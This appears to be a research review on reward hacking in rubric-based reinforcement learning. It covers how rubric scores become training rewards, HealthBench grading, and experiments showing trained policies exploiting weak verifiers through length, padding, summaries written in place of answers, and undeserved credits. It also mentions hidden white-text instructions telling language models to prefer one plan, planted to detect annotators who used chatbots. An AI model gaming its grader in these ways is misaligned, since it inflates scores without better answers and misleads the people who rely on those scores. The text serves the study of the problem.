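# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning from rubrics

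## How a rubric becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning from rubrics trains language models on tasks that have no single correct answer. A second model scores each answer against a written list of criteria, the rubric, and training maximises that score as its reward. Developers adopted the method in 2025, mainly for medical and scientific questions and for following complex instructions. Its characteristic failure is reward hacking, in which the trained model's scores rise but its answers don't improve, and sometimes get worse.

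The policy is the model being trained. The rubric is the list of criteria, and the verifier is the model that marks each criterion as met or not met. A judge scores or compares whole answers, with or without the rubric. The rubric, verifier and judge stand in for the opinion of a competent person who has read the answer. Human experts sometimes write the rubric, check a sample of the marks or read the finished answers, but a model can do any of these jobs, and often does. Whether a result counts as an improvement therefore depends on who or what judged it.

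### Why medical advice has no answer key

In reinforcement learning, a training program samples answers from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Mathematics answers are easy to score reliably. The training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used fixed rules: the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, and a program compared it with the known solution. For code, a suite of tests checked the model's solution. Wrong answers received no reward, however fluent they were. The developers avoided learned reward models in this part of the training because, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), they had seen such models become vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training.

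When someone writes that they have had a headache for three days and asks what to do, there is no single correct string to compare a response with, because two doctors could write good answers with hardly a sentence in common. A good answer has to be accurate and readable, and it has to include the signs that call for urgent care and questions about things the person left out.

Before rubrics, developers had two ways around this. They could train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, which takes many comparisons. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such models also tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. Alternatively, developers could ask a strong model to score each answer out of ten, but then the score depends on that model's own idea of quality, and it is hard to tell why an answer got a seven.

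The word "rubric" comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays consistently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria that a grader can check one at a time. For example, a fairly modest model can often tell whether an answer names the warning signs, and a person can read the answer to check the model's judgment. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that models classify single, specific properties of a text more accurately than they rate a text against a long policy.

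Gunjal and colleagues present a math problem with a checkable answer as a special case of this scheme, a rubric with one criterion of weight one. This is formally correct, but the grading differs in practice, because a program grades the math problem by comparing two numbers, while a language model has to read prose to apply other rubrics.

### From marks to an update

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions. For each question, a stronger model had already used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each one as essential (weighted 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9). During training, the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, writes sixteen answers to each question, and a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, marks every answer on every criterion. The weighted marks add up to one reward per answer, which is used to update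 the policy. In a variant, a judge reads the whole rubric and gives each answer a single mark from one to ten, so nobody has to set weights by hand, but there is no way to trace how each criterion contributed to the mark.

Where a rubric contains both things to do and things to avoid, the weights carry signs. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

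$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier finds that the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. An answer collects the weights of the positive criteria it meets, plus the absolute weights of the negative criteria it avoids, and the total of all absolute weights divides the sum. The result always lies between 0 and 1. (The rubrics on which Mahmoud and colleagues trained happened to contain only positive weights, so the second term had no work to do there.)

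Suppose the headache question has four criteria with absolute weights adding up to 14. Answer A names the warning signs, has a clear structure and gives no wrong dose, but leaves out the question about what medicines the person has taken. Answer B also names the warning signs and is as clearly structured, but it only hints at the question about medicines and gives a wrong dose of a painkiller. An unreliable verifier counts the hint as the full question and fails to detect the wrong dose.

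| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B, correct marks | Answer B, careless marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names warning signs | +5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks about medicines taken | +3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Has a clear structure | +2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| States a wrong dose | −4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Reward | | 11/14 | 7/14 | 14/14 |

What these numbers do to the policy depends on the update rule. Most of the experiments on rubrics use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains an extra network to predict how well the policy ought to do on a prompt. GRPO dispenses with that network and compares the sampled answers with one another. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

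$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the policy more likely to produce that answer again, and a negative one makes it less likely. Two other terms limit how far a single update can move the policy and how far the policy can drift from a reference version of itself.

With correct marks and a group of only these two answers, the mean is 9/14, so A's advantage is +1 and B's is −1. With careless marks, the mean is 12.5/14 and the signs swap, so the policy learns to write more like B. Because GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, the wrong dose becomes more likely along with the sound advice around it.

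Neither mistake would have done this alone. Credit for the hint only lifts B to 10/14, still below A. Missing the dose only produces a tie at 11/14, which gives the policy no training signal because both advantages are zero. For this reason, the first requirement for a reward in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) is that scores differ whenever the answers differ in quality. All-or-nothing rewards often fail that requirement. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) included a run with a binary reward and deliberately skipped the usual remedy of resampling groups with identical scores, so that the stall in training would be visible. Partial credit is a good part of why rubrics appeal to developers who use GRPO.

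A drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that it magnifies small differences when scores are close together, because an answer's advantage measures its standing relative to its peers, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it. If sixteen answers deserve the same reward but the verifier wrongly credits one of them with an extra criterion, that answer receives an advantage of about +3.9 and the other fifteen receive about −0.26 each, whether the criterion has a weight of 5 or 0.3. Verifier errors therefore have the most effect in groups where the answers are about equally good.

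### From ten principles to one rubric per prompt

Researchers used written criteria to train language models some years before anyone summed them into a GRPO reward. *Constitutional AI*, published in 2022 by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, replaced human labels for harmfulness with about ten general principles. A model read two answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle. A second model, trained on many such picks and on human labels for helpfulness, then supplied the reward. Crowdworkers compared the finished assistants.

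Mu and colleagues at OpenAI objected that principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leave a great deal to the model that applies them. They wanted control over details, such as whether a refusal contains a short apology and avoids lecturing the user. They split the desired behaviour into yes-or-no propositions, had a grader model estimate the probability that each one held, and added a weighted sum of these probabilities to an ordinary reward model's score during training. To tune the grader's instructions, they labelled 518 answers by hand. The largest grader they tried was right 93.6% of the time on those answers and the smallest 43.8%, an early sign that this kind of reward depends heavily on the grader. The propositions already worked like a rubric, though one set of rules covered a whole type of request.

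Researchers began using criteria written for individual prompts in 2025. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used a large model to write checklists for 130,000 user instructions. A judge model scored pairs of answers on each item, with help from small programs for items that code could check, and the policy learned from the better and worse answer in each pair through direct preference optimization. The researchers wanted criteria narrow enough to check objectively, partly because rewarding a bad answer often does more damage in reinforcement learning than failing to reward a good one. In their first experiments, the policy sometimes hacked the reward by writing a high-level overview of the requested response instead of the response itself. They then added a requirement to every checklist, at the maximum weight, that the answer address the request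 directly and suit its context. The same summer, Gunjal and colleagues used prompt-specific rubrics as rewards in GRPO training and reported better results than with a simple score out of ten.

### HealthBench

Much of this work trains or tests on one benchmark, HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, most of them generated by models. *Dissecting HealthBench* counts 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians across 60 countries, and a comparison in *ClinConsensus* (2026) puts the median at 11 criteria per conversation. The writing took eleven months, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026), which is a large part of why developers now so often let models write rubrics.

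HealthBench computes its score a little differently from the reward above. It subtracts penalties from the points earned, divides the result by only the positive points available, and raises any negative score to zero (*EvidenceAgentBench*, 2026). If graded correctly, Answer A would score 7/10 and Answer B 3/10. A blank answer would score zero, whereas the training formula gives it 4/14 because it states no wrong dose. When no score has been raised to zero, the two formulas rank the answers to a prompt identically, and they produce the same advantages because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

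The physicians' criteria more often describe content to include than content to avoid. In a subset of 3,474 conversations, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) counts 28,962 presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, and 12,218 absence-based criteria, which concern errors and unwanted content. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public implementation of the benchmark, reports that 39% of criteria concern completeness and 33% concern accuracy. It also repeats the original study's finding that physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 0.13, while physicians who could consult OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 0.48, about the same as those models on their own. A doctor's brief answer loses points for what it omits, so this comparison alone cannot show that the models gave better advice. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the benchmark's successor, HealthBench Professional,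 adjusts scores for response length.

Physicians wrote the rubrics, but a model, GPT-4.1, grades the answers. OpenAI tested it against 60,896 physician judgments on whether an answer met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and that the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. Physicians tended to agree on clearly good or bad answers and disagree on borderline ones. Nothing Borgohain and Mariathas measured predicted well which cases physicians would disagree on.

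That test covers only 34 consensus criteria that many conversations share, while about 85% of the criteria in the large subset just mentioned each apply to only one conversation. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-31B agreed with physicians on the shared criteria slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other. But when it graded the full benchmark, it gave another model 6.9 points more than OpenAI had reported for that model with GPT-4.1 as the grader, because it was more lenient on the conversation-specific criteria. A second open grader's score was 16.3 points higher, so a HealthBench score is hard to interpret without knowing which model graded it.

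### When the proxy climbs and quality falls

Training maximises a score called the proxy reward. Researchers were already studying how this score can diverge from quality when learned reward models were the usual proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to trace the whole course of the divergence, but collecting enough human labels would have cost too much. They instead used a large "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then trained a policy against a proxy model and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

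The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, reached a peak and then fell. The curve is simplest for best-of-n sampling, where one draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy likes most. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from its starting point, then the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

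with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted to the data. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and by $d = \alpha/\beta$ the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning a logarithm replaces the last $d$, which makes the decline slower. Larger proxy models and more training data raised the peak. The size of the policy made little difference to where the peak fell. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the standard safeguard, worked much like stopping early and bought no better gold score at a given distance.

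*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that, for best-of-n sampling, the peak gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, over a range from 600 to 300,000. Each further gain therefore requires many times more data than the last. The rise and fall is not inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount, which does no harm because the ranking stays the same. In GRPO, subtracting the group's mean would remove the constant. Errors do harm when they favour some answers over others in a direction that training can follow.

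Gao and colleagues' experiment used a large model's score, rather than human judgement, to measure quality. The curve shows a small model's score diverging from the large model's score. This is good evidence about how optimisation works, but much weaker evidence about when people would have noticed their answers getting worse.

### Two gaps between marks and quality

A rubric reward can go wrong in two places, which Mahmoud and colleagues separate more clearly than earlier work did. The first, which they call verifier failure, is the gap between the marks the training verifier gives and the marks the answer deserves under the same rubric. Answer B, for example, received 14/14 but deserved 7/14. Stronger graders that take no part in training measure this gap by marking the same answers again with the same prompt, rubric and formula. Their reference score shows how much of the proxy reward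 remains when only the grader changes.

The second gap appears even when every mark is correct. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to limitations in the rubric's design. For example, an Answer C could name the warning signs, ask about medicines, have a clear structure and state no wrong dose. It could also run to two pages and falsely claim that any headache lasting more than a day means high blood pressure. It would correctly earn 14/14, because the rubric has no criterion about length or about false claims other than the dose. Even with a perfect verifier, training would reinforce C over A. Rubrics made up mostly of presence-based criteria seem especially open to this, since a policy can nearly always add one more point to an answer, while a criterion against errors covers only the errors that its writer thought of.

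Detecting the second gap requires a grader who has not seen the rubric. This can be a physician who reads A and C side by side, or a rubric-free judge, which is a model that compares whole answers on their merits. Most experimenters use the model because it costs less, and they usually use models for the reference score too. Both measurements are uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians often disagree over borderline criteria, and in those cases there may be no single correct mark for a reference panel to recover. A rubric-free judge can also be wrong about medicine, and if it is biased toward long, confident answers, it may well prefer C.

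## Research plans that human experts preferred after rubric training

Most of the evidence that rubric training works comes from models grading other models' outputs. The main exception is *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), in which Goel, Hazra and colleagues trained a model to write research plans. Machine-learning researchers then compared its plans with those it wrote before training.

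### Goals and rubrics taken from published papers

A research plan has no answer key, and carrying one out to test it is slow and expensive. Goel and colleagues instead used published papers as a guide to what a good plan must contain. Llama-4-Maverick, a Meta model, read each paper and picked out up to three new ideas. For each idea, it wrote a research goal, fifteen criteria and a reference solution. The goal described the researchers' problem and its constraints, but not their solution. Claude-4-Sonnet, an Anthropic model, then cut each list of criteria to ten and kept the best set from each paper.

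One goal, for example, was to find an automatic way to correct the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some of its criteria repeated requirements stated in the goal, such as full automation, while others covered things the goal didn't mention, such as a rule for when to stop revising. The machine-learning training set had 6,872 goals, each from a different conference paper. A second set came from medical papers, and a third from preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

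The policy, Qwen-3-30B, received only the goal. The training verifier was a frozen copy of the same model, but it also received the criteria and the reference solution. This extra information made self-grading workable, since checking a plan for a stopping rule is easier than proposing one. The verifier first listed the plan's weaknesses, then checked the part relevant to each criterion against seven general guidelines, which covered problems such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and unnecessary cost. A criterion counted as met only if the verifier found no violation, and the reward was the share of criteria met.

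In early runs the plans grew much longer. Goel and colleagues had expected this, because longer plans are more likely to touch on each criterion and model judges tend to favour length. They responded by subtracting 1 from the reward of any plan over 750 words, so an overlong plan could never score above zero. The policy's prompt also told it not to be verbose and not to praise its own plan, adding that "we will let the evaluator decide that". The verifier's prompt warned it not to be fooled by a plan that merely says it meets a requirement. None of the ablations removes these instructions, so it is unclear how much they helped.

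### What the experts preferred

The study used 25 experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, and 100 machine-learning goals that the policy had not trained on. Three experts compared the two plans for each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison, for a total of 300 comparisons and 225 hours. They saw the rubric only after comparing the plans and were told not to go back and change their ratings, so their preferences could reflect faults that the criteria had missed.

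The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70.0% (± 5.3 points) of comparisons. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, where 8 meant a clear plan with only minor mistakes. All three experts preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the other plan for 2. This split is less decisive than it sounds, because three independent readers who each favoured the trained model 70% of the time would produce about 34 unanimous wins and 3 unanimous losses.

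The experts also answered narrower questions, with mixed results. They judged the trained model's plans better at addressing the requirements in 77.1% of comparisons, sounder in 72.5% and more likely to lead to good results in 73.4%. But they found them clearer to carry out in only 43.7% and more feasible in only 36.4%. Some noted that the untrained model's plans were simpler, but were often vague or violated an explicit constraint.

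The experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least likely to be necessary for a good plan, and gave the criteria an average of 4.3 out of 5. This is good evidence that a model can extract sensible criteria from a paper. It is weaker evidence that the lists were complete, because the experts weren't asked whether any criteria were missing.

In an initial pilot, one annotator turned out to be using a language model. The researchers then hid instructions in the guidelines in white text, such as telling any language model to prefer plan A, to catch anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot. They also had the annotation company enforce a ban on using language models.

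### Where the self-grades stopped carrying over

Goel and colleagues had no experts to consult during development, so they tracked progress with Claude-4-Sonnet. The training verifier's marks kept rising. Claude's marks rose with them until about step 120 and then began to diverge, much as the gold score did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the verifier's marks. The verifier's marks for cost and effort efficiency also rose, while Claude's fell. The experts' low marks for feasibility suggest that Claude's assessment was correct on this point. The main comparison, which produced the 70% figure, used the model from step 100, before the divergence.

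Only models judged the results for the medical papers and the preprints. When a panel of three models graded the plans with the rubrics, the trained models scored 12% to 22% higher in relative terms across the three fields. The same panel disagreed when comparing whole plans without the rubrics.

| Judge | Machine learning | Preprints | Medicine | Agreement with the experts' majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
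| Human experts | 70.0% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 62.2% | 55.9% | 60.7% | 75.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 80.0% | 64.8% | 69.1% | 73.9% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 51.8% | 29.3% | 28.5% | 50.0% |

The first three columns of figures show how often each judge preferred the trained model's plan. In medicine, Claude judged that the trained model met more of the criteria than the untrained one (43.5% against 38.8%), yet it preferred the trained model's plans in fewer than 30% of comparisons. Claude agreed with the human experts less than the other two judges did, so its preference isn't conclusive. But no physician compared the medical plans, and the evidence for improvement in medicine is much weaker than for machine learning.

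The panel was also much stricter than the experts on individual criteria. When a majority of experts marked a criterion as met, the individual models agreed only 22% to 49% of the time. Claude marked only 24.1% of the criteria as met even for the reference solutions, which Llama-4-Maverick wrote with access to the paper and the criteria, partly because these solutions left out important details. The absolute scores therefore mean little, and the argument depends on differences between models.

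A model judge can also favour answers that are worse in some respect. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a judge preferred the rubric-trained model's answers in 262 of 300 pairs, although the answers it chose almost always failed a criterion against redundancy.

### Rubrics against a single overall score

The experts compared the trained model only with the same model before training, so their preference reflects the combined effect of the data, the length limit, the guidelines and the rubrics. Measuring the rubrics' contribution would require a comparison with a model trained on the same prompts with a different reward.

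Goel and colleagues ran such a test on a smaller policy, Qwen-3-4B, with Claude as grader. The policy met 29.7% of criteria when trained with both the goal-specific criteria and the general guidelines, 20.9% with the guidelines alone, and 19.8% with the criteria alone. Model judges who did not see the rubrics preferred the plans from training with both to those from training with the guidelines alone in 63.4% of comparisons, but found them more feasible in only 16.2%. This suggests that the goal-specific criteria themselves push a policy towards complicated plans.

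Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric rewards with a plain score out of ten in medicine and science. Their best rubric method, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one mark, beat the plain score by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench figure is less reliable because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the final answers. Although physicians wrote the test criteria, a policy that had learned to exploit this grader's leniency would have kept its advantage in the test. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the policy had learned something useful.

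In a separate run, Gunjal and colleagues examined where the HealthBench gains came from, training on about 3,500 of the benchmark's own prompts and testing on 1,000 others. When the judge simply scored each answer out of ten, the trained model reached 23.9%. Letting the judge compare each answer with a reference answer, still without a rubric, raised this to 31.7%. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer gave 32.0%, rubrics written with one gave 35.9%, and the physicians' own rubrics gave 34.8%. They describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than scoring against a reference answer, but the gap is 0.3 points and has no margin of error. It seems fairer to say that a rubric or a reference answer alone helps a great deal, and that the two together help more.

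Removing the pitfall criteria, which describe errors to avoid, left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. If so, their rubrics worked almost entirely by rewarding what an answer included.

Rubrics also helped weaker judges. When Qwen-7B was the training judge, giving it a rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%, but the score barely changed with Qwen-14B. In another test, rubrics made judges of every size better at telling a clinician-approved answer from a copy that a model had deliberately made worse. Humans approved the original answers and screened the damaged ones. Spotting planted faults is probably easier than grading answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to score well.

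*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* reduces the shared-grader problem by rescoring answers with two rubric-free judges from different model families. Both judges scored every rubric-trained run higher than the run rewarded only for retrieving documents. The gains were small, from 0.637 to 0.648 in one typical case.

For everyday instructions, the usual alternative to rubrics is a reward model trained on preferences. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compared several kinds of feedback for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and only checklists improved results on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, which tests instructions with several constraints, checklist training raised the share of answers that met every constraint from 71.4% to 75.3%. Training with Skywork, a leading reward model, lowered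 it to 69.5%.

The title is too strong, though. Skywork scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard (55.1 against 54.6) and much higher on AlpacaEval (44.8 against 36.2), the two benchmarks of general conversation, where a model judges the answers. Checklists did best on instructions with explicit constraints, which are also what checklists describe. On IFEval, which is graded by programs, the gain was small. The strictest measure, the share of prompts with every instruction followed, rose from 72.5% to 72.6%. No human readers compared the finished answers.

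In the same experiments, a model wrote better training checklists when it first saw answers of varying quality and then listed the ways they could fail than when it saw only the instruction. The FollowBench scores were 75.3% and 72.8%, respectively.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why sample answers help, and argue that the best answers help most. They claim that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors at the top of the scale, where a reward has to separate excellent answers from good ones.

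The argument starts from the policy that best balances reward against drift from the starting policy. Such a policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the proxy reward and a smaller $\beta$ permits more drift. Let an answer's true quality be its rank among the starting policy's answers, from 0 to 1, and let a function $f$ turn true quality into proxy reward. Zhang and colleagues assume that $f$ only reshuffles the ranks. The amount of drift is then the same for every $f$, and the trained policy's expected quality works out as a weighted average:

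$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

Here $u$ is a proxy reward, $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of the answers that receive it, and $w(u)$ is their weight. The exponential puts nearly all the weight on high rewards. With $\beta = 0.1$, answers in the top tenth of proxy scores carry 63% of the weight and those in the bottom half carry less than 1%. If a proxy ranks the worse half of the answers correctly but reverses the order of the better half, the policy settles on answers of middling quality, no better than its starting average, as training optimizes the proxy harder. Reversing the order of only the worse half does almost no harm.

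The theorem is limited because it treats the proxy as a function of quality alone, so two equally good answers always get the same reward. In much reward hacking, however, a policy can find a feature, such as length or a confident tone, that raises the reward whatever the quality of the answer. The theorem shows where ranking errors do the most harm, but not that they are the main cause of hacking in practice.

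Rubrics have trouble distinguishing between good answers, which often get the same score. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a girl with fever, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers correctly diagnosed a clot in a large vein behind the eye, and both scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then compared the answers and revised the rubric, adding a criterion that the answer call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Under the revised rubric, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27. The new criterion is clinically sensible, but it only checks whether the answer includes this recommendation, so a policy can meet it by adding a sentence.

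The full method repeats this step, each time comparing the two answers that score highest under the current rubric. To test it, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GPT-4.1-mini as verifier. They took the sample answers from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), a better one (Gemini 2.5 Pro) or a pool of sixteen strong models. The win rates below are for medical questions, against a stronger version of the policy. The last two columns show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better, with ties counted as errors.

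| Answers used to refine the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench | Agreement, stronger answers | Agreement, weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One pair, good model | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One pair, better model | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four pairs, better model | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four pairs, sixteen models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

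Better sample answers mainly improved agreement on the stronger answers, which is consistent with the argument. The last two rows fit it less well, because variety improved the policy but slightly lowered that agreement. Even the best rubrics matched GPT-4.1's top choice among strong answers less than half the time. Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers gave a higher win rate (25.8%) than training with a rubric written from the prompt alone.

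GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers for the win rates. Zhang and colleagues did this to keep a mismatch between rubric writer and judge from confounding the comparison, but it means the win rates measure only how GPT-4.1 judges the answers. Those judgments can improve without a matching gain on HealthBench. When they trained an ordinary reward model and added Gemini's answers to its training data, the policy's win rate rose from 26.8% to 30.7% while its HealthBench score stayed at about 0.30. The rise in HealthBench scores with refined rubrics is therefore more persuasive than the win rates, since physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria.

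In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then fell quickly on both measures. Policies trained on rubrics refined with four varied pairs also declined, but much later.

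## A weak verifier in medical and science training

In the research-plan experiment, either the verifier or the rubric could have caused the training verifier's marks to diverge from an outside judge's. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data-labelling company Scale AI isolated the verifier's effect by training the same model on the same prompts and rubrics, once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one. They then had three stronger models re-mark the answers.

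### Same rubrics, different graders

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It was trained with GRPO on medical prompts in two runs and on science prompts in two others, writing sixteen answers to each prompt. The prompts and rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection of machine-written rubrics. The verifier graded all of a rubric's criteria in a single call and gave a short explanation for each.

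The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI. GPT-4o-mini was a realistic choice because Gunjal and colleagues had also trained against it. The main reason to train against a weaker grader is cost. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) put the price of grading 1,000 HealthBench answers at $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, marking one criterion at a time, and $0.45 with the open model Gemma 4 26B, marking three at a time. At those prices, grading the roughly 96,000 answers in one of their 100-step training runs would cost nearly $13,000 with Claude and $43 with Gemma.

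The reference panel was GPT-5.4 (OpenAI), Gemini 3 Pro (Google) and Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic). Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each candidate verifier's marks with the panel's majority verdict on 1,000 prompts per field, using answers from the untrained policy. In the table below, wrong credits and wrong refusals are shares of all marks, so the two figures and agreement add up to 100%.

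| Field and verifier | Agreement with panel | Wrong credits | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Another candidate, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did far worse: it agreed with the panel on 61.9% of medical criteria and wrongly credited 37.1%. Goel and colleagues used a Qwen3 model of the same size as their training verifier, though theirs had reference solutions.

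### Counting undeserved credit

A gap between the verifier's reward and the panel's reward doesn't show whether the policy is earning its new marks honestly. For that, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at newly credited criteria, which the training verifier rejected at the start of a stretch of training and credited at the end of it. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel members reject:

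$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{k \in N_t} w_k\, u_k}{\sum_{k \in N_t} w_k}$$

Here $N_t$ is the set of criteria, across all prompts, that the verifier newly credits at checkpoint $t$. The weight of criterion $k$ is $w_k$, and $u_k$ is 1 if every panel member marks that criterion as not met and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the verifier newly credits four criteria with weights 5, 4, 3 and 3. All three panel members reject the criterion with weight 4, two of them reject one with weight 3, and the panel accepts the others. Only unanimous rejections count, so the exploitation rate is 4/15, or 27%. If two rejections were enough, it would be 7/15, or 47%. The unanimity rule also means that if GPT-5.4 is lenient in the same way as the two OpenAI verifiers, the resulting credits aren't counted as exploitation.

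In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the exploitation rate began at 39%. By a rough calculation, the verifier's ordinary errors account for most of this, even though it agrees with the panel on 83% of criteria. The panel gave the untrained policy about a quarter of the available reward, so suppose that 25 of every 100 criteria are met. GPT-4o-mini credits about 18 of those and about 10 of the 75 unmet criteria, so more than a third of its credits are undeserved before training. The same calculation gives about 18% for GPT-OSS-120B. The change during training still needs explaining.

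### Rising marks and falling scores

Under the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate in medicine is about what we would expect from the strong verifier's ordinary error rate.

Undeserved credits accumulated during training. GPT-4o-mini's reward was still rising at the last checkpoint in both fields, while the panel's reward peaked around the middle of training. Chance errors alone could raise the rate, because they make up more of what the verifier newly credits once the policy stops improving, but they would come and go without raising the total reward.

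HealthBench provides a partly separate check, because the policy didn't train on its physician-written criteria. GPT-4.1 graded the answers to a fixed set of 1,000 conversations. The first row below shows the panel's reward on RubricHub prompts, and the other two rows show HealthBench scores.

| Medical run | Step 0 | 100 | 200 | 250 | 350 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier, panel reward | 0.246 | 0.332 | 0.365 | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.360 |
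| Weak verifier, HealthBench | 0.214 | 0.255 | 0.293 | 0.291 | 0.285 | 0.277 |
| Strong verifier, HealthBench | 0.214 | 0.266 | 0.303 | 0.307 | 0.319 | 0.316 |

With the weak verifier, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues say a quarter, but the loss calculated from their scores is 19%.) With the strong verifier, the score rose until step 350 and then held nearly steady.

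The weak verifier did modest damage by these measures. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini still finished well above its starting point, and mainly missed out on the further gains made by the policy trained against the strong verifier. Both measures use rubrics, however, so neither would detect harm that the rubrics don't cover.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-verifier medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies wrote better answers and earned more reward from the panel, but their exploitation rates again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

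### Why the type of error matters

Verifier errors don't always lead to hacking. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier error and concluded that whether hacking occurs depends less on how often a verifier is wrong than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

The mathematics of random error shows why. Let $c$ be 1 if a criterion is truly met and 0 if not. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that the verifier credits an unmet criterion, and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a met one. The expected mark $m$ is

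$$\mathbb{E}[m \mid c] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,c$$

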